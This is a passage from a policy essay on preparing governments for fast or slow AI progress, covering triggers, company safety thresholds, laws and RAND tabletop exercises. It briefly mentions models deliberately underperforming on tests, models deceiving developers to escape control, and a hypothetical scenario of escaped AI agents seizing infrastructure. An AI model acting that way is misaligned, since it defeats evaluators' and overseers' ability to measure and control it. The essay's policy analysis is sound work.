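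The treatment of jobs has a different weakness, which Sarma and colleagues recognise. Waiting for job losses before responding works if the losses build up over several years. If AI automated much of office work at once, retraining might fail because comparable new jobs did not appear. The systems a government would need to respond also take years to legislate and set up, so it has to build them before it has evidence of job losses.

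### The argument from unequal costs

Many people think governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, companies could release dangerous systems without safeguards and governments could respond with chaotic rules. If it arrives in 2050, a government that started preparing in the 2020s has apparently lost little, since it just has trained staff and testing laboratories somewhat earlier than it needed them.

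*Radical Optionality*, a set of proposals for governments, makes a very strong version of this argument. It argues that if governments accept that transformative AI may come in the near or medium term, "virtually anything" that even slightly improves the odds of a good outcome is worth the cost. Its immediate recommendations are more modest and include reporting requirements, secure channels for disclosure and whistleblower protections.

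Sarma and colleagues reply that this reasoning can justify almost any level of spending. A measure is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by more than the cost divided by the damage. For a hypothetical catastrophe that would do $10 trillion in damage, a $1 billion measure would need to lower the probability by only 1 in 10,000 to break even. Nobody can measure a change that small, so supporters of nearly any proposal can claim to achieve it.

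The opponents can make a similar claim. If a government allowed only a few licensed companies to build powerful AI, it might lower the chance of catastrophe by keeping the technology away from terrorists. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this could also raise the chance, because thousands of products would then rely on the same few models and share their flaws. If a planner doesn't know whether a rule makes catastrophe more or less likely, the size of the catastrophe isn't a reason to adopt it.

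Premature rules also have drawbacks that are hard to see. According to Sarma and colleagues, such rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back defensive uses of AI and discourage research whose absence nobody will notice. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a rule that classes all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk, which would cover software that merely reads text from scanned forms as well as software that decides who gets a job.

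In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it to hide their messages. It imposed export controls and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan rightly use this as a warning, although it also shows that a government can reverse a bad rule. They concede that waiting can do harm too. In the early days of internet worms, teenagers could bring down major websites, and government action on cybersecurity might have reduced the damage.

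The argument that preparing unnecessarily does less harm than being unprepared is much stronger for hiring testers than for restricting what companies may build, because a government that hires testers it doesn't need loses mostly money. The argument also holds only for measures that would be ready in time.

### Testing the label on two measures

"No-regret" is rarely true in decision theory's formal sense of regret, because almost every measure requires a government to give up something it would rather have kept in at least one future. "Low-regret" is more accurate but still needs checking. A planner can ask what the government would give up for a measure if progress is slow, whether the measure would be ready in a take-off, and whether it could do harm.

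One cheap measure is a bigger budget for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. Fist and colleagues want it to have at least $84 million a year, and the Institute for Progress had earlier recommended a staff of 184. A budget of $84 million a year would cost $336 million from 2027 to 2030, or about 25 cents per American per year. If AI progress is slow, the testers would still have useful work, because agencies would be buying AI systems and criminals would be misusing them.

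The budget would pay for itself if it reduced expected damage by $84 million a year. For an accident or attack costing $10 billion, the agency would have to lower the annual chance by 0.84 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of one agency. For a $1 trillion disaster, lowering the annual chance by about 1 in 12,000 would be enough, but nobody could verify that the agency had done it. The case for the budget is therefore stronger if it rests on several ordinary benefits, such as better government purchasing and early warning of cyberattacks.

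In a take-off, CAISI would probably be only partly ready. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, an agency that started hiring that year might have only months to prepare. But testers can start work as they arrive, so a partly staffed CAISI would still be useful. CAISI could do harm if it gave a dangerous model a reassuring score, and Sarma and colleagues describe how quickly AI tests become outdated or too easy to game. Staff who work inside AI companies, as Fist and colleagues propose, might also become reluctant to criticise them. These risks seem manageable, and the measure counts as low-regret.

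Expanding the electricity grid for data centres is much more expensive. Among other reforms, Fist and colleagues propose a fund that might raise $15–25 billion over five years from the companies that own the largest data centres. They cite a projection that data centres will use 9–17% of US electricity in 2030, up from 4–5% in 2024. If progress is slow, demand could be near the bottom of that range or below it, leaving new lines underused. The proposal limits the damage by making developers contribute to insurance for other customers. The lines would also have some value without AI, since factories and homes need a reliable grid.

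New transmission projects take about ten years on average to plan, permit and build, so a line started now would open around 2036. That is before 2040, Ege Erdil's median date for full automation, but years after the take-off that Kokotajlo expects. A line that opened during a take-off would let companies train and run more AI, which could make a loss of control worse. Fist and colleagues would answer that the US needs electricity to stay ahead of China, and that the lead gives it time for safety work.

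Expanding the grid is a reasonable investment if AI keeps progressing at its recent pace for another decade, which makes it a bet on the middle scenario. If it appears on a low-regret list, a minister who funds the whole list could spend most of the money on that scenario without having decided to. But some parts of the proposal are cheaper and quicker. For example, data centres could connect sooner if they agreed to reduce their consumption whenever the grid was congested.

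Governments can sometimes make an expensive measure less risky by starting with a small version. Fist and colleagues want the government to build a data centre secure enough to protect AI models from foreign spies. They quote RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a trial facility and $277–345 million for a large one. If AI progress slowed after the trial, the government could stop there and use the facility for sensitive work. If progress accelerated, it would already have a tested design and a safer place to examine a model that might try to escape.

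Preparing for accidents and attacks can also be worthwhile in less dramatic futures. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects frequent AI accidents as companies and governments connect AI agents to already complicated systems. The important measure for a country is then its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents. In an invented example, a country that gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to accidents ends up worse off than one that gains 80 and loses 10.

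Jackson explores the value of resilience in four scenarios between radical abundance and catastrophe. All four assume that advanced AI brings large benefits, so they can't show that resilience would be useful if AI achieves less than expected. Some resilience measures surely would be, because hospitals and power companies need protection from hackers anyway.

### Economic policy by scenario

None of the three questions is easy to answer for economic policy, because a measure that suits gradual change may be useless if change is sudden. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published economic policy ideas, many of them from economists, grouped by how strongly AI might affect the economy.

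| Scenario | Ideas |
|---|---|
| Nearly all scenarios | Grants for training workers, tax incentives to retain and retrain staff, closing corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for AI infrastructure |
| Moderate disruption | Help for workers displaced by AI, modelled on aid for those who lose their jobs to foreign trade; taxes on computing power or AI output |
| Fast disruption | A national fund that owns stakes in AI, value-added taxes, new taxes on business wealth |

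Training grants belong in the first row only because of the word "nearly". They suit gradual change much better than sudden automation, as the earlier example of retraining accountants showed. A government could still fund them as a good investment for slower futures, as long as it didn't count them as preparation for a take-off.

The taxes in the second row have the opposite problem. A tax on AI output could replace some lost income tax if machines took over much of people's work, but in a slow future it would discourage companies from adopting a technology that was already spreading too slowly. Anthropic would have to pay such a tax, so it is not a neutral judge of when a government should introduce one.

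The policies designed for fast disruption are the hardest to introduce quickly. The United States has no national value-added tax, and creating one would require a major law and a new collection system. A national fund would also get a smaller stake for the same money if it waited until the fast scenario was obvious. In a hypothetical example, $10 billion buys 2% of a company worth $500 billion, but only 0.5% after the company's value has quadrupled. If the fund buys early and AI disappoints, taxpayers lose money. Buying in stages would reduce both risks but not eliminate them.

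To deal with the delay, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments prepare now but pay out more only once people start losing work. Governments would make room in their budgets for higher unemployment benefits, expand the capacity to retrain people, and design benefits that workers keep when they change jobs. If AI advanced slowly, governments would have spent money mainly on administration, and workers who changed jobs for other reasons would still keep their benefits.

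This fits the mixed evidence of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed with the journalist Derek Thompson that AI was affecting the labour market slowly. Thompson pointed out that unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. The disruption observed so far is too small to justify large new payments. But AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effects on employment, so a labour ministry can't assume it will have time to write the legislation after serious disruption begins.

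Narayanan and Kapoor support stronger safety nets for a different reason. They expect gradual change, but they think better protection would reduce public anxiety about AI. They also suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. People who expect a take-off and people who expect decades of adjustment can therefore support the same unemployment system, but they would still disagree about how much money to set aside for it. A fund that could support 2% of workers for a year might last less than three weeks if 40% lost their jobs at once.

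## Plans with triggers: flood defence and AI thresholds

A government that can't afford to prepare fully for an AI take-off can agree now on what it will do later and what will trigger those actions. Flood engineers already plan this way, and London has had such a plan since 2012. Governments may get less than a year's warning from AI, though, compared with the decades that engineers get from sea level.

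### How adaptive pathways work

Haasnoot, Kwakkel, Walker and ter Maat described the best-known version of the method in 2013, in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*. Planners list possible measures and work out the point at which each would stop being enough. They express that point as a level, such as 40 centimetres of sea-level rise, and later estimate when it might be reached.

Suppose a town's sea wall protects it until the sea has risen by 40 centimetres. The wall is enough for 100 years if the sea rises 4 millimetres a year, but only 40 years if it rises 10 millimetres a year. Experts who disagree about the rate can still agree that the wall fails at 40 centimetres, so planners can work out what should come next without knowing how likely each rate is.

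They then draw a map that looks like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends where the measure stops being enough, and the stations on it show which other measures the town can still switch to. The town could raise the wall and later build a barrier across the river mouth, or build the barrier straight away. Some choices rule out later measures. If the town lets developers build houses right behind the wall, for example, it may never be able to raise the wall.

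Finally, the planners choose a first measure, some signposts to watch and a trigger for each later measure. The trigger has to come before the point of failure, because the next measure takes time to put in place. If a barrier takes 30 years to plan and build, and the sea rises 4 millimetres a year, the sea will rise another 12 centimetres during the work. The town therefore has to start when the rise reaches 28 centimetres.

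### London's plan for 2100

The Thames Barrier has protected London from storm surges since 1982, and its designers allowed for sea-level rise until 2030. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012 to decide what should follow. Its planners used a central estimate of about 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100. They also considered an extreme case in which the highest water levels would be 2.7 metres higher than now.

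The agency compared several routes instead of designing for either case. These included higher river walls with a modified barrier, a new barrier further downstream, and a permanent barrage with locks for ships. Under the central estimate, the existing barrier could last until about 2070, so London did not need to choose between the expensive options yet. In the meantime, the agency would maintain the defences and councils would keep riverside land free for bigger ones.

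The agency uses ten indicators to decide whether to change the dates. Some are physical, such as mean sea level, the height of surges and the condition of the walls. Others concern people, such as the amount of building on the flood plain. The agency reviews the indicators every five years and the whole plan every ten.

The ten-year review led to an updated plan in 2023, which brought two deadlines forward. Defences upstream of the barrier must now be raised by 2050, 15 years sooner than under the original plan. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often, which leaves engineers less time to maintain it. Higher walls upstream would reduce the number of closures. The agency also moved the choice of a long-term option from about 2050 to 2040, but still requires that option to be working by 2070. It now allows about 30 years for design, permits and construction, up from 20. If 30 years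 is right, the original schedule would have delivered the new defences ten years late, even with a perfect forecast of sea level.

The barrier's history shows why the agency watches several indicators. In the winter of 2013–14 it closed the barrier 50 times, a record. If the government had used the number of closures as the trigger for building the new barrier, it might have started construction. But heavy rain had filled the river and caused most of the closures, and the agency closed the barrier only a few times in each of the next few winters. Slow reviews of several indicators protect the plan from such false alarms, and the agency has time for slow reviews because the sea rises slowly.

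The reviews are good evidence that a public body can revise its planned dates when conditions change, but weaker evidence that triggers lead to expensive action, because no minister has yet had to fund a new barrier.

### Lead times when the danger keeps doubling

In the sea-wall example, the planners subtract the rise they expect during construction. On some measures, AI capability grows by doubling, so a planner has to divide instead. If *L* is the lead time and *D* is the doubling time, work has to start when capability reaches the dangerous level divided by 2 to the power of *L*/*D*.

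GO-Science cites METR task lengths of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which imply one doubling about every three months. At that rate, work on a safeguard that takes a year to build has to start four doublings before AI reaches the dangerous level, when it is at one sixteenth of that level, or about 6%.

The table shows the starting point as a share of the dangerous level for three doubling times. The middle doubling time comes from METR's latest update, and the longest is METR's older estimate for 2019 to 2025.

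| Lead time | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 31% | 55% |
| 1 year | 6% | 10% | 30% |
| 2 years | 0.4% | 1% | 9% |

Suppose a government decides that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete software tasks that take an expert a month, or about 170 hours. For a safeguard with a one-year lead time, the trigger would be about 11 hours if the length of task AI can complete doubles every three months, and 52 hours if it doubles every seven. AI had already passed the 11-hour trigger by February 2026, according to the 12-hour estimate.

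Construction is also only part of the lead time. If officials check the signpost every three months, take six months to pass a law and need another year to build the safeguard, the whole process can take up to 21 months. At the fastest pace, that is enough time for seven doublings, so the trigger must be set at 1/128 of the dangerous level, or about 80 minutes. GPT-5 passed that level in August 2025, scoring 2 hours and 17 minutes.

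A trigger that low would also cause many false alarms, since AI that can do tasks that take an expert 80 minutes may never manage tasks that take a month. The government can raise the trigger by doing the slow parts in advance. If it passes the law now and checks the signpost monthly, the delay falls to 13 months and the trigger rises to more than eight hours. London's planners did something similar when they kept land free for defences they might never build.

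### What METR's newest figures change

In November 2026, METR published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take an expert about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, work on a safeguard with a one-year lead time would need to start when models reach about a tenth of the dangerous level, which is slightly later than a sixteenth.

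Going from a 40-hour week of work to a month takes about two doublings. Counting from the date of the update, AI would reach that level around July 2027 at METR's current pace, or in February 2028 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. A safeguard that takes a year to prepare, begun in December 2026, would be ready in time only at the older pace.

The new figure is lower than expected from a three-month doubling time, which would have turned February's 12 hours into about 96 by late November. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because METR changed its tasks and the February figure was very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the February figure a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every three months, that interval covers 11 months of progress, almost the whole lead time of the safeguard.

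Long tasks are hard to measure because few people have been timed doing them. The version of its test that METR (2026) released in January had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The new test has longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of its human times are also estimates.

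The growth rate of AI time horizons seems better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the older data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the task lengths too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would shift the estimated date when AI reaches a dangerous level by about four months in either direction. A careful planner would therefore start four months early.

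Even a reliable doubling time may not continue, because some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nearly three of the seven and a half doublings in GO-Science's figures were between 4 and 30 minutes, so the three-month pace may partly reflect easy doublings that AI has already completed.

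Ordinary work also differs from a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in practice and 41 times what Google found. A constant 33-fold gap would be about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace on METR's chart, but Naam argues that the gap is growing.

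A labour ministry could reasonably use that extra time, because most jobs are closer to OpenAI's messy internal tasks than to METR's tidy ones. A cybersecurity agency should be more cautious, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether a break-in has worked, and METR's tests consist largely of tasks with results that are similarly easy to check. The two bodies would therefore need different signposts for the same models.

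### The thresholds AI companies set for themselves

AI companies already have triggers of their own. In the best-known statement of the idea, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky calls them "if-then commitments". If a model gains a certain dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company must have certain safeguards in place or delay releasing the model, or even developing it further. People who expect such a model next year and people who expect it in 2045 can sign the same commitment, because most of the burden comes only when the condition is met.

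Anthropic adopted a policy like this in 2023, and other companies followed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR review of 12 published company policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight contained conditions for halting development.

The companies have set different thresholds for the same danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to cause, and Anthropic has no cybersecurity threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

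The individual policies also have gaps. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most companies judge a new model by how much risk it adds beyond the AI already available. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, models may become very dangerous without any of them reaching the threshold. Many companies also don't make clear whether the attacker they have in mind is a novice or an expert.

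Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold based on expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate expected harm with and without AI by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, then take the difference. They then adjust for how the company releases the model, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. They give illustrative numbers for cyberattacks, though their starting estimate of worldwide damage ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological attacks, because there are hardly any past attacks to check it against.

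For AI that automates AI research, they propose a trigger based on speed. An auditor would measure the trend in AI progress and check whether a new model breaks it. This would cover the wording that all three companies use. But a break in the trend is visible only after the acceleration has begun, so this trigger gives governments the least warning in the scenario where they need it most.

### What happened when models reached the thresholds

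Some of these triggers have worked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers either reported early-warning alerts or could not rule out that their models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's tests could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons, so in May 2025 the company treated the model as having crossed it and put stronger safeguards in place as a precaution. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed its threshold.

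Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons, has been harder to apply. In April 2026 it wrote that Claude Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave the kind of help the threshold describes, if the wording is taken literally. It thought the literal reading was a poor guide to the real risk and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but a company that writes a threshold and also decides what it means can avoid almost any obligation by reinterpreting or rewording it.

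A numerical threshold would leave less room for reinterpretation, though it can be just as hard to apply. In Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 raised the quality of participants' laboratory plans 1.82-fold. Claude Opus 4.5 raised it 1.97-fold, just under the limit of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so 1.97 may not really differ from 2. They add that a model may deliberately do worse if it recognises that it is being tested.

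In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0. The previous version had named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but put off setting a threshold. The new one dropped the category, although Anthropic still tests for it. Version 3.0 also removed the promise to stop training unilaterally if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. It separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead.

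Most groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold games failed because of the same difficulty, since each player gained by leaving the cost to others. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) had noticed an earlier sign of it in AI policy, where Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. A voluntary trigger is therefore most likely to fail when competition is fiercest, which is probably also when a take-off is closest.

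### Triggers in law

A company can't rewrite a law that becomes inconvenient. European and Californian law both use the amount of computation used to train a model as a trigger. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

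Computation has a big advantage as a signpost because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. An EU developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold.

But computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less reliable over time. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then within two years developers can match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computation. A fixed threshold will miss those models, and it may also catch harmless ones, such as a large model with modest abilities.

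The two laws deal with this differently. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, which they can extend by another three. It can also apply the rules to a dangerous model below the threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it is safe. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. At the current pace measured by METR, capability would double about three times between recommendations.

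Laws also set triggers for reporting incidents, and these often come too late. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that both laws usually require a report only after harm has happened. Under California's SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer will see the theft but may never learn of the harm, because the stolen model runs on somebody else's computers. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, which SB 53 requires developers to report even if nobody is hurt.

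Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event would trigger immediate escalation, even if no one had been harmed yet: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and the developer's loss of control. They took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. When they applied the criteria to ten incidents, five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international action. One of those three was an alleged plot involving the poison ricin, so people would still argue about which incidents the criteria exclude.

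Another criterion adds up small incidents with the same cause. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised deepfakes an hour at its peak, and a regulator that assessed each image separately might never have found one serious enough to escalate. Some harms, such as chatbots worsening users' mental illness, have no clear beginning. For these, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in their rate, as banks do with fraud. This would suit gradual disruption from AI, but a sudden emergency gives no time to establish a normal rate.

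Governments have the most experience with automatic triggers in programmes that support workers. In the United States, extra weeks of unemployment benefit begin in a state once its insured unemployment rate (roughly, the share of covered workers claiming benefits) averages at least 5% over 13 weeks. That average also has to be at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a faster version, which Congress has not adopted. It would pay individuals as soon as the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year.

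Neither trigger was designed for AI, and no government seems to have passed one that was. If half the people in an occupation that employs 2% of the workforce lost their jobs, unemployment would rise by only one percentage point, which might not start the extra benefits. If AI kept insured unemployment at 6% for years, the rate would stop rising, and the basic rule's 120% requirement would end the extra benefits while just as many people were out of work. A government could add a trigger for job losses within a single occupation and remove the requirement that unemployment keep rising.

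### Should a trigger act automatically?

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating signposts as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay hard for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what a threshold means once it is reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody could have foreseen. They would use indicators to structure regular assessments, without committing anyone to a particular response.

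Anthropic's trouble with its threshold for novel weapons supports them. The point about past milestones is less convincing. Nobody had agreed beforehand what to do when AI passed the bar exam, so the lack of a response isn't evidence that triggers fail. Anthropic and OpenAI had attached actions to their thresholds, and in 2025 they took those actions.

On the other hand, a commitment without a trigger is easy to postpone. Mengesha argues that without plans agreed in advance, governments and companies will either freeze in a crisis or improvise, often without knowing what the others intend. Companies have an interest in staying vague, because a written trigger exposes their trade-offs and limits their freedom to respond to competitors. Each new model also seems only a little more capable than the last, so someone can always argue for waiting for the next one before acting.

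Mengesha's remedy is a public registry of if-then plans. Companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. An authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if its trigger was met and it did nothing. This would make delay expensive, but somebody would still have to decide whether a trigger had been met. Mengesha accepts that badly set triggers do damage, because false alarms destroy trust in the system and missed warnings let harm build up.

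How automatic a trigger should be depends largely on how much harm a false alarm would do. If acting on a false alarm does harm *C*, and failing to act on a real one does harm *H*, acting is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is real is above *C*/(*C* + *H*). Suppose missing a real alarm does 20 units of harm. Calling an emergency meeting or requiring extra tests over a false alarm might do 1 unit, so a government can safely make these responses automatic if the alarm has at least a 5% chance of being real. Banning the training of new models over a false alarm might do 20 units, which raises the required chance to 50%, so a minister should look at the evidence first.

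The minister still needs a deadline, or the decision will be put off. A law could require the minister to publish a decision, with reasons, within 30 days of the trigger, and impose a temporary measure if the minister missed that deadline. The Thames plan is similar but has no temporary measure. No sea level automatically starts construction of a new barrier, but the agency has to choose an option by 2040, a date known in advance.

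Sarma and colleagues come close to this with their trigger for reassessing plans, which is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help. They don't say how often it would have to succeed. If half the time is enough, AI would reach two-week projects in about March 2027 at the current pace of progress measured by METR. A government that wanted to use this trigger would then have about three months to settle the definition and decide who would carry out the reassessment.

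## Tabletop exercises on very rapid AI progress

A trigger is useful only if officials know what to do when AI reaches it, who should do it and whether the law allows it. Governments can look for gaps in advance with a tabletop exercise, a guided discussion in which participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis. The organisers tell the players what has happened, so the players don't have to choose between scenarios and can't prepare only for the middle one. Even so, players in AI exercises have got stuck, often because they couldn't tell who had caused the crisis or what the AI could do.

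### How RAND's exercises work

RAND runs a large series of tabletop exercises called "Day After AGI". It had earlier used the same format to study the spread of nuclear weapons, and then for the exercises described in its *Strategic Information Warfare*. In the latter, senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through an imaginary conflict with Iran. RAND ran that exercise six times in five months, revising it along the way.

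By October 2025, RAND had held 52 AGI sessions using nine crisis scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, who works on the series. At two hours a session, that is an average of about 13 or 14 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how the exercise works. Ten to 16 people, who need no preparation, play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they discuss what to recommend. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss it again. Some groups also discuss what the government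 could have done beforehand.

Note-takers record what the players disagreed about, which capabilities they wanted and which playbooks they needed. A playbook is a written plan for responding to one kind of emergency. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several sessions and publish a report.

The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are much as they are today, except where the scenario changes them. The exercises therefore test how today's government would cope with a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but not how it would cope after several years of adapting to steady progress.

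### "Robot Insurgency", turn by turn

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. As the first turn begins, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible.

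In every session, the players' advice depended on who or what they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped control, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. It would be very hard for the United States to mobilise against China while also seeking its help.

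The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

All four groups now wanted to attack the agents, but they didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but didn't know which ones were at risk or whether the government could shut them down. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and internet networks that officials would use to coordinate. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage.

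Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others warned that people might wreck equipment that the country needed for its recovery. They agreed only that the government needed a clear message.

The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening critical infrastructure's defences, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They called these measures "no-regret", but meant only that the measures would be appropriate after an attack, whoever was responsible.

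The invented losses below show when such a response is better than acting on a suspicion. For simplicity, there are only two suspects.

| First response | Loss if China attacked | Loss if a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 20 | 90 |
| Work with China | 80 | 30 |
| Protect systems and investigate | 40 | 45 |

Protecting systems and investigating has the lowest expected loss if the probability that China attacked is between about 27% and 69%. Outside that range, the government does better by acting on its suspicion. Investigators who could identify the attacker at once would cut the expected loss from 42.5 to 25 if the two suspects are equally likely, but only from 27 to 21 if the government is already 90% sure it was China.

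The players wanted the government to invest in faster attribution (working out who is behind an attack). By this reasoning, the investment is most valuable if the early evidence in a real attack is as inconclusive as it was in RAND's first turn. RAND chose to make that evidence inconclusive, so the exercise can't show how often early evidence would be inconclusive in real attacks.

The OpenAI hacking incident mentioned earlier has since made the scenario seem more plausible. OpenAI disclosed it publicly in July 2026, but a government would find it much harder to trace an attack if the developer kept quiet or didn't know that its models were responsible.

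### Other RAND scenarios

In "Two Moonshots", which RAND ran six times, players are uncertain about AI's abilities. US intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for government support because its system has crossed a threshold that the company says represents AGI. The players must decide whether to believe each claim.

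Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players' advice varied with what they thought AGI would mean. Players who expected whoever reached AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. Since everyone had the same scenario, much of this disagreement probably came from their prior beliefs. Readers of climate ranges behaved similarly in the experiments described earlier.

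In the "Viral Uplift" scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic while several governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten sessions with 119 participants, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. The players disagreed about whether AI changes the nature of biological threats or only makes existing ones worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. They most wanted better disease surveillance and early warning. These would also help against a natural pandemic, so they are more plausibly low-regret than anything useful only against a rogue AI.

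Girven also mentioned a "Cyber Surprise" scenario, whose results RAND planned to publish later. In another version, the players act as business and civil society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a page on a public discussion site.

There is good reason to include players from outside government. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on five RAND exercises, interviews and published research. They consider it unlikely that governments alone can manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because private companies do most of the advanced research, the technology changes faster than regulation, and governments do not directly control many of its effects. All the players in "Robot Insurgency" were officials or analysts. They repeatedly wanted companies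 to shut machines down, but no company representative was there to say whether a company could or would do so.

### Exercises with serving officials and legislators

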